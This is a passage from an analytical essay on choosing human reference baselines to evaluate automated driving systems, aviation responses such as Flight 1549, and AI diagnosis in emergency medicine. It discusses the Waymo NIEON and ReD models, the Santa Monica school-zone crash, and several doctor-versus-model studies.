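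The simulation probably put the ADS at a disadvantage by making its total delay longer than usual, because it gave each part of the software a delay that the part would exceed only 5% of the time. But the test was also simpler than real driving. Most reconstructions left out surrounding traffic, and each crash had only one reconstruction even though the evidence was often incomplete.

NIEON's results depend on the speed of the car it takes over. In one crash, its injury risk was slightly higher than that of the driver in the real event. That driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at the ADS's speed, which was the limit, and did not slow down before the impact.

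The version SAE published in April 2026 gives the same figures as the 2022 paper, so those figures describe software that is now about four years old. In both versions, Scanlon and colleagues describe NIEON as a driver who "does not exist in the human population". Ordinary people can respond as NIEON does in one emergency, but nobody does so every time. Scanlon and colleagues point out that even someone who always responded like the average driver would probably crash much less often than average. Many of real drivers' crashes happen in their bad moments.

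### A model that has to choose

ReD, the reference driver that Waymo introduced in June 2026, removes some of NIEON's artificial advantages, such as the ability to try three manoeuvres and keep the best. Schumann and colleagues built the underlying model on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to bring about what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in lane and not crash.

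The model represents the driver's beliefs about another car as a set of possible paths. At first, it gives more weight to paths on which the other car obeys the rules, for example by staying in its lane or giving way. Once the car breaks a rule, the model increases the weight on paths with further rule-breaking.

Surprise accumulates faster when the driver's current plan would turn out worse on those paths. Once surprise reaches a fixed level, the model searches for a better plan, which can involve braking, steering or both. The 0.2-second pedal change delays braking but not steering, which helps the model reproduce the difference between people's braking and steering times.

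The model can also revise its plan. In one simulated emergency, an oncoming car cut steeply across the road. The model made a new plan after 4.2 seconds but made little more than small adjustments, because it could not predict where the other car would go. By 4.8 seconds the cars were closer, a gap had opened and the model steered into it. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator data with recordings of real driving, likewise finds that drivers in these emergencies notice the danger, wait and then respond. A model that always responded as soon as it recognised the danger would not reproduce this delay.

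Active inference also gives the driver a reason to seek information, for example by moving to see around an obstacle. Schumann and colleagues found that removing this incentive made almost no difference in their emergencies. They accept that without it, their model would resemble a standard engineering method for planning under uncertainty. So the case for using ReD as a baseline depends more on how well it matches people than on whether the theory behind it is true.

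### How closely ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency. They ran 896 simulations of a car ahead braking hard and compared the results with published findings about how quickly and how hard people brake. The model reproduced the main patterns, including slower responses when the gap was larger. It also tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high speeds, but existing studies aren't detailed enough to test that prediction properly.

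For the oncoming car, the researchers used the Leeds simulator experiment by Johnson and colleagues, which tested 21 or 22 people at each angle of approach. The model usually escaped on the same side as people, and it crashed often at the angle where most people crashed. But the researchers had adjusted its settings by hand until it matched people in these two kinds of emergency, so the agreement is only modest evidence.

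The Canadian intersection experiment was a fairer test, because the researchers kept the settings fixed. A car turned right on a red light in front of a driver who had a green one. It either pulled away from a standstill or rolled through without stopping, and 26 people faced each version. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'. Like the drivers, it usually avoided the car that had stopped but often hit the one that rolled through.

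The model fits steering times less well. People in Leeds started steering sooner when the oncoming car came only partly into their lane. The model did not show this difference, and it typically steered at least half a second later than they did. Schumann and colleagues suspect the poorer fit arises because people differ in how much they prefer braking to swerving, but they have not established the cause.

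The model also gives every simulated driver the same settings, although some people are quicker or more cautious than others. It can therefore indicate what a typical driver might do in an emergency, but it gives a poor estimate of how many drivers would have avoided the crash.

Pedestrians are a more serious gap. The published tests include only one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver. Schumann and colleagues say that the model needs further work to represent how people detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. The published model also leaves out darkness, glare and fog. Waymo may have extended its internal version, but anyone citing ReD to judge a pedestrian crash would need to show that it works for pedestrians.

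*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that rule-based benchmarks can handle only one to three road users, and proposes learning a reference driver from a large dataset of human driving. A learned driver might handle crowded streets better, but ordinary driving contains few emergencies to learn from. When Schumann and colleagues tested an existing learned model on the Leeds emergency, it matched people's behavior poorly, which they think was partly because its training data lacked emergencies.

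### Whether the reference driver should share human limits

Some of the features that make ReD realistic also make it crash. In the intersection test, a version that did not expect other drivers to give way avoided nearly every collision, and so did a version that predicted the other car's path without any uncertainty. People reasonably expect others to give way, because a driver who prepared for every possible violation would keep braking for cars that were about to stop. The version without uncertainty did well partly because the other car happened to follow the predicted path. If that car had turned back, an early swerve could have caused a crash.

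It is harder to justify copying the limit on how many plans a person can consider. That limit contributes to ReD's frequent crashes when an oncoming car heads straight at the driver. An ADS that crashed in the same situation would look no worse than ReD, even if a more thorough search would have found a way out. A person with a second to think can reasonably be excused for missing it. The excuse is less convincing for an ADS, which can compare many more plans in that time, though it would be just as uncertain about what the other driver will do.

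NIEON might be a tougher standard in such a case, because one of its three manoeuvres could happen to work. ReD, the newer model, behaves more like a person but may sometimes be easier for an ADS to match. Developers could run both. If the ADS and ReD both crash but NIEON does not, the engineers know that an escape existed and can ask whether the ADS could have identified it in time.

### Judging one crash by an attentive driver

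An always-attentive baseline prevents the maker of an ADS that hits someone from defending it by pointing out that many people would have been looking at their phones. The baseline also suits a single event, since investigators can replay the crash with a reference model. Waymo did something like this after its car struck a child in Santa Monica. It said that an attentive driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

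Results from a single simulated driver can look more certain than they are. In the example of the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a car at 40 km/h with NIEON's brakes stops in time if the driver responds within about one second. The ADS braked after 1.2 seconds. A reference driver with a response time of 0.8 seconds would stop, so the ADS would fail the comparison. If the response time were 1.1 seconds, the reference driver would hit the pedestrian too, and the crash might seem unavoidable. Both times are plausible for attentive people. A more informative test would run the crash with a range of response times and report what share of attentive drivers would have stopped. Scanlon and colleagues mention varying the response time as a possible extension.

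### Who sets the test

Waymo builds both models and uses them to judge its own cars, which gives it an incentive to make the modelled drivers slow to respond. Even an extra tenth of a second at 40 km/h moves the start of braking by 1.1 metres. Kusano and colleagues explain that Waymo sets how demanding NIEON is by adjusting the fixed part of its response time. Waymo uses a quicker modelled driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. It also counts a collision with a child as a serious-injury event at a lower predicted risk (1.5%) than a collision with an adult pedestrian (10%). These choices are reasonable, and Waymo says it makes its targets stricter over time, but the company still sets the standard for its own cars.

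Waymo also chooses the scenarios, and the mix can determine which driver has fewer crashes. Suppose an ADS crashes in 10% of pedestrian scenarios and 30% of cut-ins, while the reference driver crashes in 20% of each. In a test with 80 pedestrian scenarios and 20 cut-ins, the ADS has 14 crashes and the reference driver has 20. With 20 pedestrian scenarios and 80 cut-ins, the ADS has 26 and the reference driver still has 20.

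Waymo reduces this problem by requiring comparable or better results within each group of similar conflicts, so good results with pedestrians cannot offset poor results with cut-ins. The mix of scenarios within a group can still affect the result. The company draws scenarios from crash records, dash cams and its own driving, stages many of them on a test track, and then alters speeds or positions to make them more urgent. It avoids using too many scenarios in which NIEON would easily avoid a crash or could never avoid one, because those do little to separate good driving from bad. This makes sense for a test, but the share of scenarios that an ADS passes does not estimate how often it will crash on the road.

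The test also doesn't count later collisions that follow an evasive maneuver, such as when the ADS swerves into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian and another car then hits it. Kusano and colleagues leave these collisions out because they would have to guess how the other driver would behave. A company could therefore improve its score with swerves that create new dangers, unless its other tests caught them.

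Waymo has responded to such concerns mainly by being open about its methods. It has published NIEON's general method and the research behind ReD. The ReD research appeared in *Nature Communications*, with three authors from Delft University of Technology and four from Waymo. Waymo has also released the research code and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies such as SAE to agree on how to use reference models. ReD doesn't require anyone to mark events by hand, which removes one source of judgement and makes it practical to run thousands of scenarios.

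Publishing the research code lets outsiders find mistakes by testing it on other drivers and emergencies. The licence allows benchmarking for academic or applied research publications but not commercial use, so a rival company could not simply adopt the code to test its product. The code also does not show which settings and scenarios Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. A regulator could address much of this by choosing the scenarios itself and keeping some of them secret until the test. It could also run models from different developers. BMW has an openly available one, though Schumann and colleagues found too little published testing to compare it properly with theirs.

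Even if people agreed on a model, they would still have to decide what to call it. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* presents NIEON as an ideal state for a human driver, one in which the driver performs better than a typical driver. Waymo presents ReD, which builds on the same ideas about surprise, as a "careful and competent" driver, the phrase used in British law and the UN rules. But the research behind ReD aimed to reproduce what people do, including their crashes, and researchers did not select the volunteers in the simulator experiments for care or competence. ReD may approximate the legal standard for emergencies well, but showing this would require comparing it with drivers who meet that standard, such as people who have passed a demanding driving assessment.

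## Whether to judge only the reaction or also the driving before it

A reference driver that takes over at the start of a conflict inherits the speed the automated driving system (ADS) had chosen. If that speed was too high, comparing reactions will not reveal it. People disagreed about this after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

### What happened in Santa Monica

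At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned left into 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one on the kerb side, went towards the front of it and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

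These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, published in March and may still revise. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph stretch.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the road safety agency's own investigation, describes the child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. In the later account, the SUV was waiting in traffic. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also describes the vehicles as stopped in the opposing lane.

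Double-parked cars outside a school suggest that children are getting out, so they give a driver more warning than a queue at a stop sign does. Either way, there were other reasons for care, since NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may matter for legal fault, but children often cross in the wrong place, and a careful driver near a school allows for it.

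Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting a girl, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time.

Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from 9 November, mentions the NHTSA investigation but no result. NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, choose a speed in them and detect groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions, but the answers are blacked out.

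### How much the approach speed mattered

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the car's speed from that of its reaction. It assumes that every driver brakes at a constant 7 metres per second squared, the girl comes into view at the same distance each time, and any contact happens at the same point on the road.

Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres of braking, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car began to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have.

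The company's statement gives neither response time. Suppose the human would have taken 0.8 seconds, which makes the ADS's time 0.5 seconds. The girl then came into view when the point of contact was 7.4 metres ahead. With that distance fixed, the results at other approach speeds would be:

| Approach speed | ADS, braking after 0.5 s | Attentive human, braking after 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits her at 22 mph | hits her at 25 mph |
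| 20 mph | hits her at 14 mph | hits her at about 20 mph |
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops 0.8 m short | hits her at 9 mph |
| 12 mph | stops 2.7 m short | stops 1.1 m short |

A person who approached at 12 mph would have stopped in time despite the slower reaction. This conclusion does not depend much on the assumed 0.8 seconds. Even if the ADS had braked the instant the girl appeared and the person had braked 0.3 seconds later, the person would have stopped at about the point of contact.

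The ADS itself would have stopped in time from 15 mph. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The real car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph requires a fall of only 15² = 225. This holds for any response time and braking force, provided that both are the same at the two starting speeds.

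The fixed point of contact probably makes slowing down look less useful than it was. The girl came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. If the car had arrived slightly later, she might have got clear.

Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the 15-mph limit moments before the crash. That may be true, but the car's speed at the crash does not prove it, because the car had recently turned from a stop sign and was probably still gaining speed. In the example above, it had about 5 metres between the end of the 15-mph stretch and the place where the girl came into view. Ordinary acceleration of about 1.3 metres per second squared could have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in that distance.

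### Why the verdicts differ

Waymo did not name the model behind its 14-mph figure, but it was presumably NIEON, which starts with the same speed and position as the ADS. Such a comparison only covers what happens from that starting point, so it cannot show that a different speed or position would have led to a better result.

The ADS does at least as well as the human in every row. If it had approached at 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at 22 mph, with a serious risk of killing her, and the company could still have said that an attentive human would have hit her harder. At 12 mph, it would not have hit her at all. A fleet could drive too fast past every school and still pass this test, as long as its cars reacted quickly.

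Koopman (2026) made this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* within about a week of the crash. He argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to apparent risks, and that a child stepping out from between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary risk. He accepts that models that start with the conflict are useful, but says they do not cover negligent failure to respond to a risky setting. He also told Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

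One reply is that the car was already going slowly. Billy Riggs, who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed (KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The table supports his point about severity. But he compares the car with many drivers, while Koopman asks about careful ones. A speed limit is a maximum, so a driver can keep to it and still be careless.

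Still, a car going 17 mph in a 25-mph zone hardly fits Koopman's description of a "robot driver that obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". A lot depends on why it was going 17 mph. If it had slowed because of the school and the queue, it had anticipated some danger, and the dispute is only about whether it slowed enough. If it was still accelerating to 25 mph after the turn, its low speed was luck. The car's records should show which explanation is right, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for the car's planned paths and an explanation of its decisions. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

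Waymo's newer reference model, ReD, is another possible answer. When Waymo introduced it in June, the company said the model could represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. The published evidence for this is thin, because Schumann and colleagues tested the model only on emergencies that another vehicle caused, not on a street where a pedestrian might be hidden.

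An earlier model in the same line of research, described in the 2023 paper *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, did cover that case. A simulated driver approaches a large object, such as a parked bus, that may hide a pedestrian. The driver slows down, and moving left in the lane brings the hidden area into view sooner. If nobody is there, the driver speeds up again. The simulation was meant to show that this caution can emerge from the model's general principle, without a separate rule for parked buses. Using such a model to judge the Santa Monica crash would also require showing that it slows about as much as a careful person does.

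### How to measure caution

The most direct method is to have the reference driver take over earlier, when the car turned into 24th Street, and choose its own speed past the queue. Investigators would then have one result that compares reactions, starting from the ADS's own speed, and another that compares everything the two drivers did from the turn onwards.

Starting the comparison earlier creates a timing problem. A slower car would have been further back when the girl stepped out and might never have been on course to hit her, while a car doing 25 mph might already have passed. Neither driver deserves credit for happening to be somewhere else, so a fair simulation would have the girl step out at many different moments and record how often and how hard each driver hit her.

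Evaluators also have to decide how early the comparison should start. If it starts before the trip, it includes the choice of route and the decision to drop a passenger outside a school at 8:30. Those are reasonable things to ask a taxi company about, but they are not part of driving. A sensible place to start is the first sign of risk that a careful driver would have acted on. Here that was no later than the drop-off in front of the school.

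Another method is to ask whether the car could have stopped for someone who stepped out at a given distance. With speed v, response time t, braking a and distance d, it can if:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

For a distance of 7.4 metres, the highest safe speed is about 16 mph for the ADS and 13.5 mph for the attentive human. A quick reaction therefore lets a driver go a little faster at the same level of risk, and it would be a mistake to insist that an ADS pass a school at exactly the speed a careful person would choose. On these numbers, the car in Santa Monica was only about 1 mph too fast. (The calculation is too crude for anyone to rely on a difference that small.)

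The formula does not determine the distance, though, and people can step out much closer than 7.4 metres. To stop for a child three metres ahead, the human would have to be driving below 7 mph and the ADS below 9 mph.

Recording how fast people drive past the same school would give a more realistic standard. But if many of them speed, as Riggs says, the recordings would reproduce the average-driver baseline and its faults. The researchers would first have to select careful drivers by something other than speed, because selecting them by speed would assume the answer.

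The Chandler simulations offer some evidence that Waymo's cars avoid conflicts, and Waymo gives the example of slowing to let another car turn left across the Waymo car's path. But the researchers did not run NIEON in the cases that never became conflicts, so they could compare the ADS in those cases only with drivers who had been in a fatal crash, which is a low standard for caution.

Evaluators also have to measure caution when nobody gets hurt. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a software fix, but NHTSA says most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after the company considered the fix complete. Riggs, who looked into the Austin cases, says the cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. Waymo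 has pointed out that none of the events involved a collision. Driving past a stopped school bus is still dangerous when every child stays on the pavement, but a test of crash reactions would not count it.

### The danger of hindsight

After a crash, someone can always name a lower speed that would have prevented it. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in Changing Lanes, a newsletter that favours driving automation, discusses this worry at length. Professional drivers differ in how cautiously they pass parked cars, and we usually decide whether they were careful enough only after something has gone wrong. If people judge an automated driving system the same way, they will treat every collision as proof that it should have slowed down, and no system can be cleared of fault.

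The essay nevertheless rejects this defence for Santa Monica, because a driver could have noticed the school, the time of day, the crossing guard and the children beforehand. That seems right, even though the essay relies on the early account, which included double-parked vehicles. The calculation of stopping distances relies more on hindsight, because it uses the distance at which the girl appeared, which no driver could have known in advance. The signs of risk justify slowing down, but they don't establish that a driver should have chosen 12 mph rather than 15.

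Investigators could reduce the problem by showing experienced drivers the video, stopped just before the girl appears, along with videos of similar streets where nothing happened, and asking how fast they would go. The drivers would not know which video ended in a crash. If most of them chose 17 mph or more, it would be hard to call the car careless.

They could also look at the whole fleet's conduct near schools. NHTSA asked how often each car had driven through a school zone or dropped off passengers in one. Whatever happened on 23 January, whether the cars have learned some caution depends on whether they routinely drive more slowly at drop-off time than when the street is empty.

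### What caution costs

Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres beside a school adds only five and a half seconds. Slowing to 12 mph wherever a person could be hidden could add much more, since a five-kilometre trip takes about seven and a half minutes at a steady 25 mph and more than fifteen at 12 mph. Passengers who find the delay unbearable may go back to driving themselves.

Changing Lanes warns that a higher standard might lead companies to keep their cars out of complicated streets, where any single collision would be hard to defend. The standard could also delay cars that are already safer than average, which is the harm the RAND researchers stressed. The essay treats this objection as the hardest to dismiss, but replies that an ADS which also takes care around children would replace just as many drunk and exhausted drivers. That is true once such a system exists, but waiting for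 it would still do harm, though teaching a car to slow down near schools should take much less time than building a new system.

The essay proposes firm requirements for places where the risk is obvious in advance, such as school zones during operating hours, construction sites and the streets around a stadium after a match. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would say beforehand that a bad outcome does not automatically mean fault.

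Firm rules avoid hindsight, and a company can program them, but they apply only within fixed boundaries. The girl crossed 12 metres past the end of a 15-mph zone, where she was no safer than inside it. Extending the zone by half a block would have covered this crash, but the next child could cross just past the new sign. Rules like these can set a minimum for caution but cannot replace it, since a careful driver does not speed up merely because a sign permits it.

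### A car door in the way

Six days before the Santa Monica crash, a robotaxi from Zoox, another driverless taxi company, hit the door of a parked vehicle as its driver opened it. The driver may have suffered a minor hand injury. In a statement that Koopman quotes, Zoox said the robotaxi had identified the door and tried to avoid it, but "contact was unavoidable".

Here the car's position may matter more than its speed. Suppose an open door sticks out by one metre, and a robotaxi passes 0.7 metres from the parked vehicle at 25 mph. If the door opens when the robotaxi is 8 metres away, the robotaxi reaches it in 0.7 seconds. A system that takes 0.5 seconds to respond has almost no time left to brake or steer. An attentive human reference driver, who takes 0.8 seconds to respond, would also hit the door from that position, so the crash would count as unavoidable. A robotaxi passing 1.2 metres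 away would miss the door even if it didn't react.

Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have slowed or moved left if someone had just parked in a busy shopping street, or if anyone was visible in the vehicle. He does not claim to know whether either was true, and Zoox has not released the video. The case against Zoox is therefore weaker than the case against Waymo, where the reasons for caution are on record. A parked car's door rarely opens as another car passes, and moving left can bring a car closer to oncoming traffic or a cyclist. The person opening the door also normally has a duty to check first. If the parked vehicle looked empty and there was no room to the left, a careful driver might well have hit the door too.

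## Emergencies in aviation and medicine

A driver in a sudden conflict has a second or two to act, while airline pilots and emergency doctors often have minutes, and years of training in how to use them. The extra time and training remove some of the difficulty of using a human baseline, but the verdict still depends heavily on which human an evaluator picks.

### Flight 1549 and the missing 35 seconds

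On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

Investigators wanted to know whether Captain Sullenberger could have reached a runway. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how they recreated the flight in a simulator in Toulouse. Pilots tried to glide to LaGuardia or to Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey, and reached a runway in 8 of the 15 usable runs.

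The investigators had fully briefed these pilots on what was coming, and the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. Sullenberger first had to work out what had happened and which places he could reach. When the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds to allow for this, the pilot did not make it back.

Only one run included the delay, and a single failure proves little, since two of the seven immediate returns to the same runway also failed. But a rough calculation supports the result. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engine power sinks about 1,600 feet per minute and glides at most 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. Flight 1549 was at roughly 2,800 feet, enough to glide at most 7 miles in a straight line. After 35 seconds of gliding, it would have had less than 1,900 feet left, enough for at most 4.7 miles. The end of one LaGuardia runway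 was 4.5 miles away when the birds hit, but the aircraft was flying away from it and would have lost more height turning back.

When the test results came out in 2010, CBS News ran the headline "NTSB: Sully Could Have Made it Back to LaGuardia", but explained in the article that the river was still the better choice in the circumstances. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) quotes an Airbus filing that took the same view. The headline was true only of a pilot who needs no time to understand an emergency. Comparing Sullenberger with that pilot is like comparing a driver with a model that has a response time of zero.

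The briefed pilots' performance could still be a reasonable target for a machine. Suppose an automatic system could recognise the loss of thrust and calculate the aircraft's gliding range within a second. The simulator runs show roughly what the aircraft could physically do, so engineers could expect the system to match them. But a company claiming that the system was better than a human pilot would have to compare it with pilots who did not know what was coming.

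Turning back at once might not have been the right decision. Nearly half of the simulator runs failed, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because an aircraft that fell short would have had nowhere else to land. Someone who knew these odds and had unlimited time to decide might well have chosen to land on the river too.

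The 35-second allowance seems reasonable. Sullenberger took the controls 12 seconds after the birds hit, asked for the checklist 5 seconds later, and told controllers after a minute that they might end up in the Hudson. But the investigators tested only that delay, so nobody can tell from their tests whether a pilot who decided in 15 seconds would have made it back.

### A landing that almost no pilot could make

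The same investigation exposed a baseline that was too demanding in a different way. The A320's certification for ditching, or landing on water, assumed the aircraft would come down at an angle of about half a degree. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees, a poor landing by the certification standard, and the impact broke open part of the fuselage.

Pilots then made 12 usable attempts at the same landing in the simulator. In 11 of them, the plane descended at angles of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using an unusual technique met the target. All the pilots flew in daylight, expected the engines to fail, and were in no physical danger if they made a mistake.

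Sullenberger aimed to keep the aircraft safely above its minimum approach speed and believed he had, but in the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below that speed, which made the landing harder. The NTSB attributed this partly to stress and workload. His landing was still within the range that skilled pilots achieved in much easier conditions.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers show that pilots can meet ditching targets without "exceptional skill or strength". Anyone who sets an expert baseline for an AI system could similarly check how often experts meet it. A machine may have to meet a standard that no human can, but its makers should not call that standard human performance.

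### Startle and surprise

Professional training does not remove the shock of an emergency. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a physical and emotional response to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. It begins within about a tenth of a second with a reflex that includes blinking and raising the shoulders. Surprise is a response to something unexpected and hard to explain, such as a display that goes black.

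In one experiment, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator. Lightning struck in one scenario, and in another heavy cargo broke loose and pitched the nose up. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The more startled the pilots said they had been, the more slowly they answered, but surprise made no significant difference.

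The finding about surprise is less convincing than the one about startle. The researchers explained both terms to the pilots beforehand, so the pilots must have expected something odd to happen. Also, the clicking task measures how much attention a pilot has to spare, not how well the pilot flies.

An earlier experiment by Casner and colleagues tested flying more directly. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, 18 pilots dealt with a stall, a dangerous change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. They responded more slowly and followed the procedures less accurately when the event was unexpected. Pilots who expect an emergency are therefore a stricter baseline than the same pilots taken by surprise.

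### Checklists as judgement prepared in advance

Airlines give pilots checklists because people think less clearly under stress. A checklist gives a pilot in an emergency steps that other people had time to think through. Philosophers see the same promise in programming a car in advance.

A checklist works only if its writers foresaw the situation. Airbus had designed its three-page dual-engine failure checklist for use above 20,000 feet, because aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. Flight 1549's first officer followed the first part and spent 30 to 40 seconds of a three-and-a-half-minute emergency trying to restart the engines, without knowing how badly the birds had damaged them. The crew never reached the part about ditching. The airline's training had the same gap, because at least one engine always restarted in its simulator exercises.

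One of Sullenberger's best decisions was to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, almost at once, although this step came much later in the checklist. This kept the power on and preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling. The NTSB concluded that a crew who followed the checklist in order would not have reached that step.

An evaluator who used following procedure as the baseline here would have marked the pilot down for something that improved the outcome. An AI system that carried out every step correctly could have done worse than he did. The baseline is still tempting because it is easy to check.

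### Language models and emergency doctors

Some medical emergencies leave doctors only seconds, but recent comparisons with AI mostly concern diagnosis, which can take minutes or hours. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 79 randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two doctors read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three stages. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. These are the shares of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close:

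| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published a version in April 2026 with 76 patients. According to the medical information service epocrates, o1 scored 67.1% on triage and the doctors scored 50.0% to 55.3%, which puts o1 nine patients ahead of the better doctor. o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better, so the doubts about this comparison mostly concern the human baseline.

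Both doctors specialized in internal medicine (Fortune, 2026). In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post in the newsletter You Can Know Things, an emergency physician points out that headlines about AI beating emergency doctors were false because the researchers had not tested any.

The post also argues that the test measured the wrong skill. An emergency doctor's first job is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. With only five places on a list for chest pain, the doctor would include rare but deadly causes. Suppose the patient turns out to have pneumonia. A list consisting of a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a torn aorta, a collapsed lung and fluid around the heart would score badly, even if those were the right things to rule out first. (The problem is probably smaller in this study than in a typical waiting room, because all these patients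 were ill enough to be admitted.)

Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments came closer to that job. In 18 teaching cases, they counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. An early version of o1 typically included 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors did. With so few cases, the test could have missed a real difference. Still, a model that is much better than doctors at naming the final diagnosis may not be much better at spotting danger.

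### What the written record leaves out

The doctors in the Boston comparison could not see that a patient was grey and sweating, press on the abdomen, or ask another question, as an emergency doctor can. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey stresses that they gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time. Taking away the patient probably weakens the human baseline, because doctors lose information they are trained to use, which a model that reads only text could not have used anyway.

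However, the record also helped both sides, because it contained what the staff who met the patient had thought worth writing down, including a presumptive diagnosis at triage and, later, the emergency doctor's reasoning. The model was building on the work of the same staff it was said to have outperformed, and nobody graded their diagnoses. The second-opinion doctors also had no other patients waiting, and the published methods do not set them a time limit, so in those respects their task may have been easier than that of a doctor on shift. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by also grading the diagnosis the treating doctor recorded at the time.

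Other studies used different human baselines. MIRA, an AI agent described in *Nature* in 2026, orders tests, plans treatment and questions a simulated patient. According to Nature Asia, the patient is another AI agent whose answers match real clinical notes. The Decoder reports that on 311 emergency cases MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed team that included residents, doctors still in training. MIRA's lead is about 10 percentage points over the specialists and about 17 over the mixed team.

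Both sides worked under identical conditions, but these can still favour one side. Doctors do not normally learn about a patient through an AI stand-in. The simulated patient cannot look unwell or mention a symptom that the original doctor failed to record.

*Performance evaluation of large language models* tested 15 junior emergency doctors and five models on 154 patients from a Chinese hospital. The doctors got 77.5% of the main diagnoses right, and the best model got 90.0%. This is weak evidence about how the models would compare with senior doctors, who normally help the junior ones.

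*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026), a Greek study, compared seven models with 25 emergency physicians, who had assigned an urgency level to 39,375 patients as they arrived, asking a senior colleague when unsure. The best model chose the same level as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. The study counted the doctors' levels as correct, so no model could outscore them, and a model that correctly disagreed with a doctor was marked wrong. The 61.7% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often two of the doctors would have agreed about the same patient. If they agreed 65% of the time, it would be a good score.

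A study by Taylor and colleagues avoided several of these problems by testing an AI triage tool in live use. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. The baseline was nurses' ordinary work with real patients. This comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it cannot show whether the AI alone would do better than a nurse.

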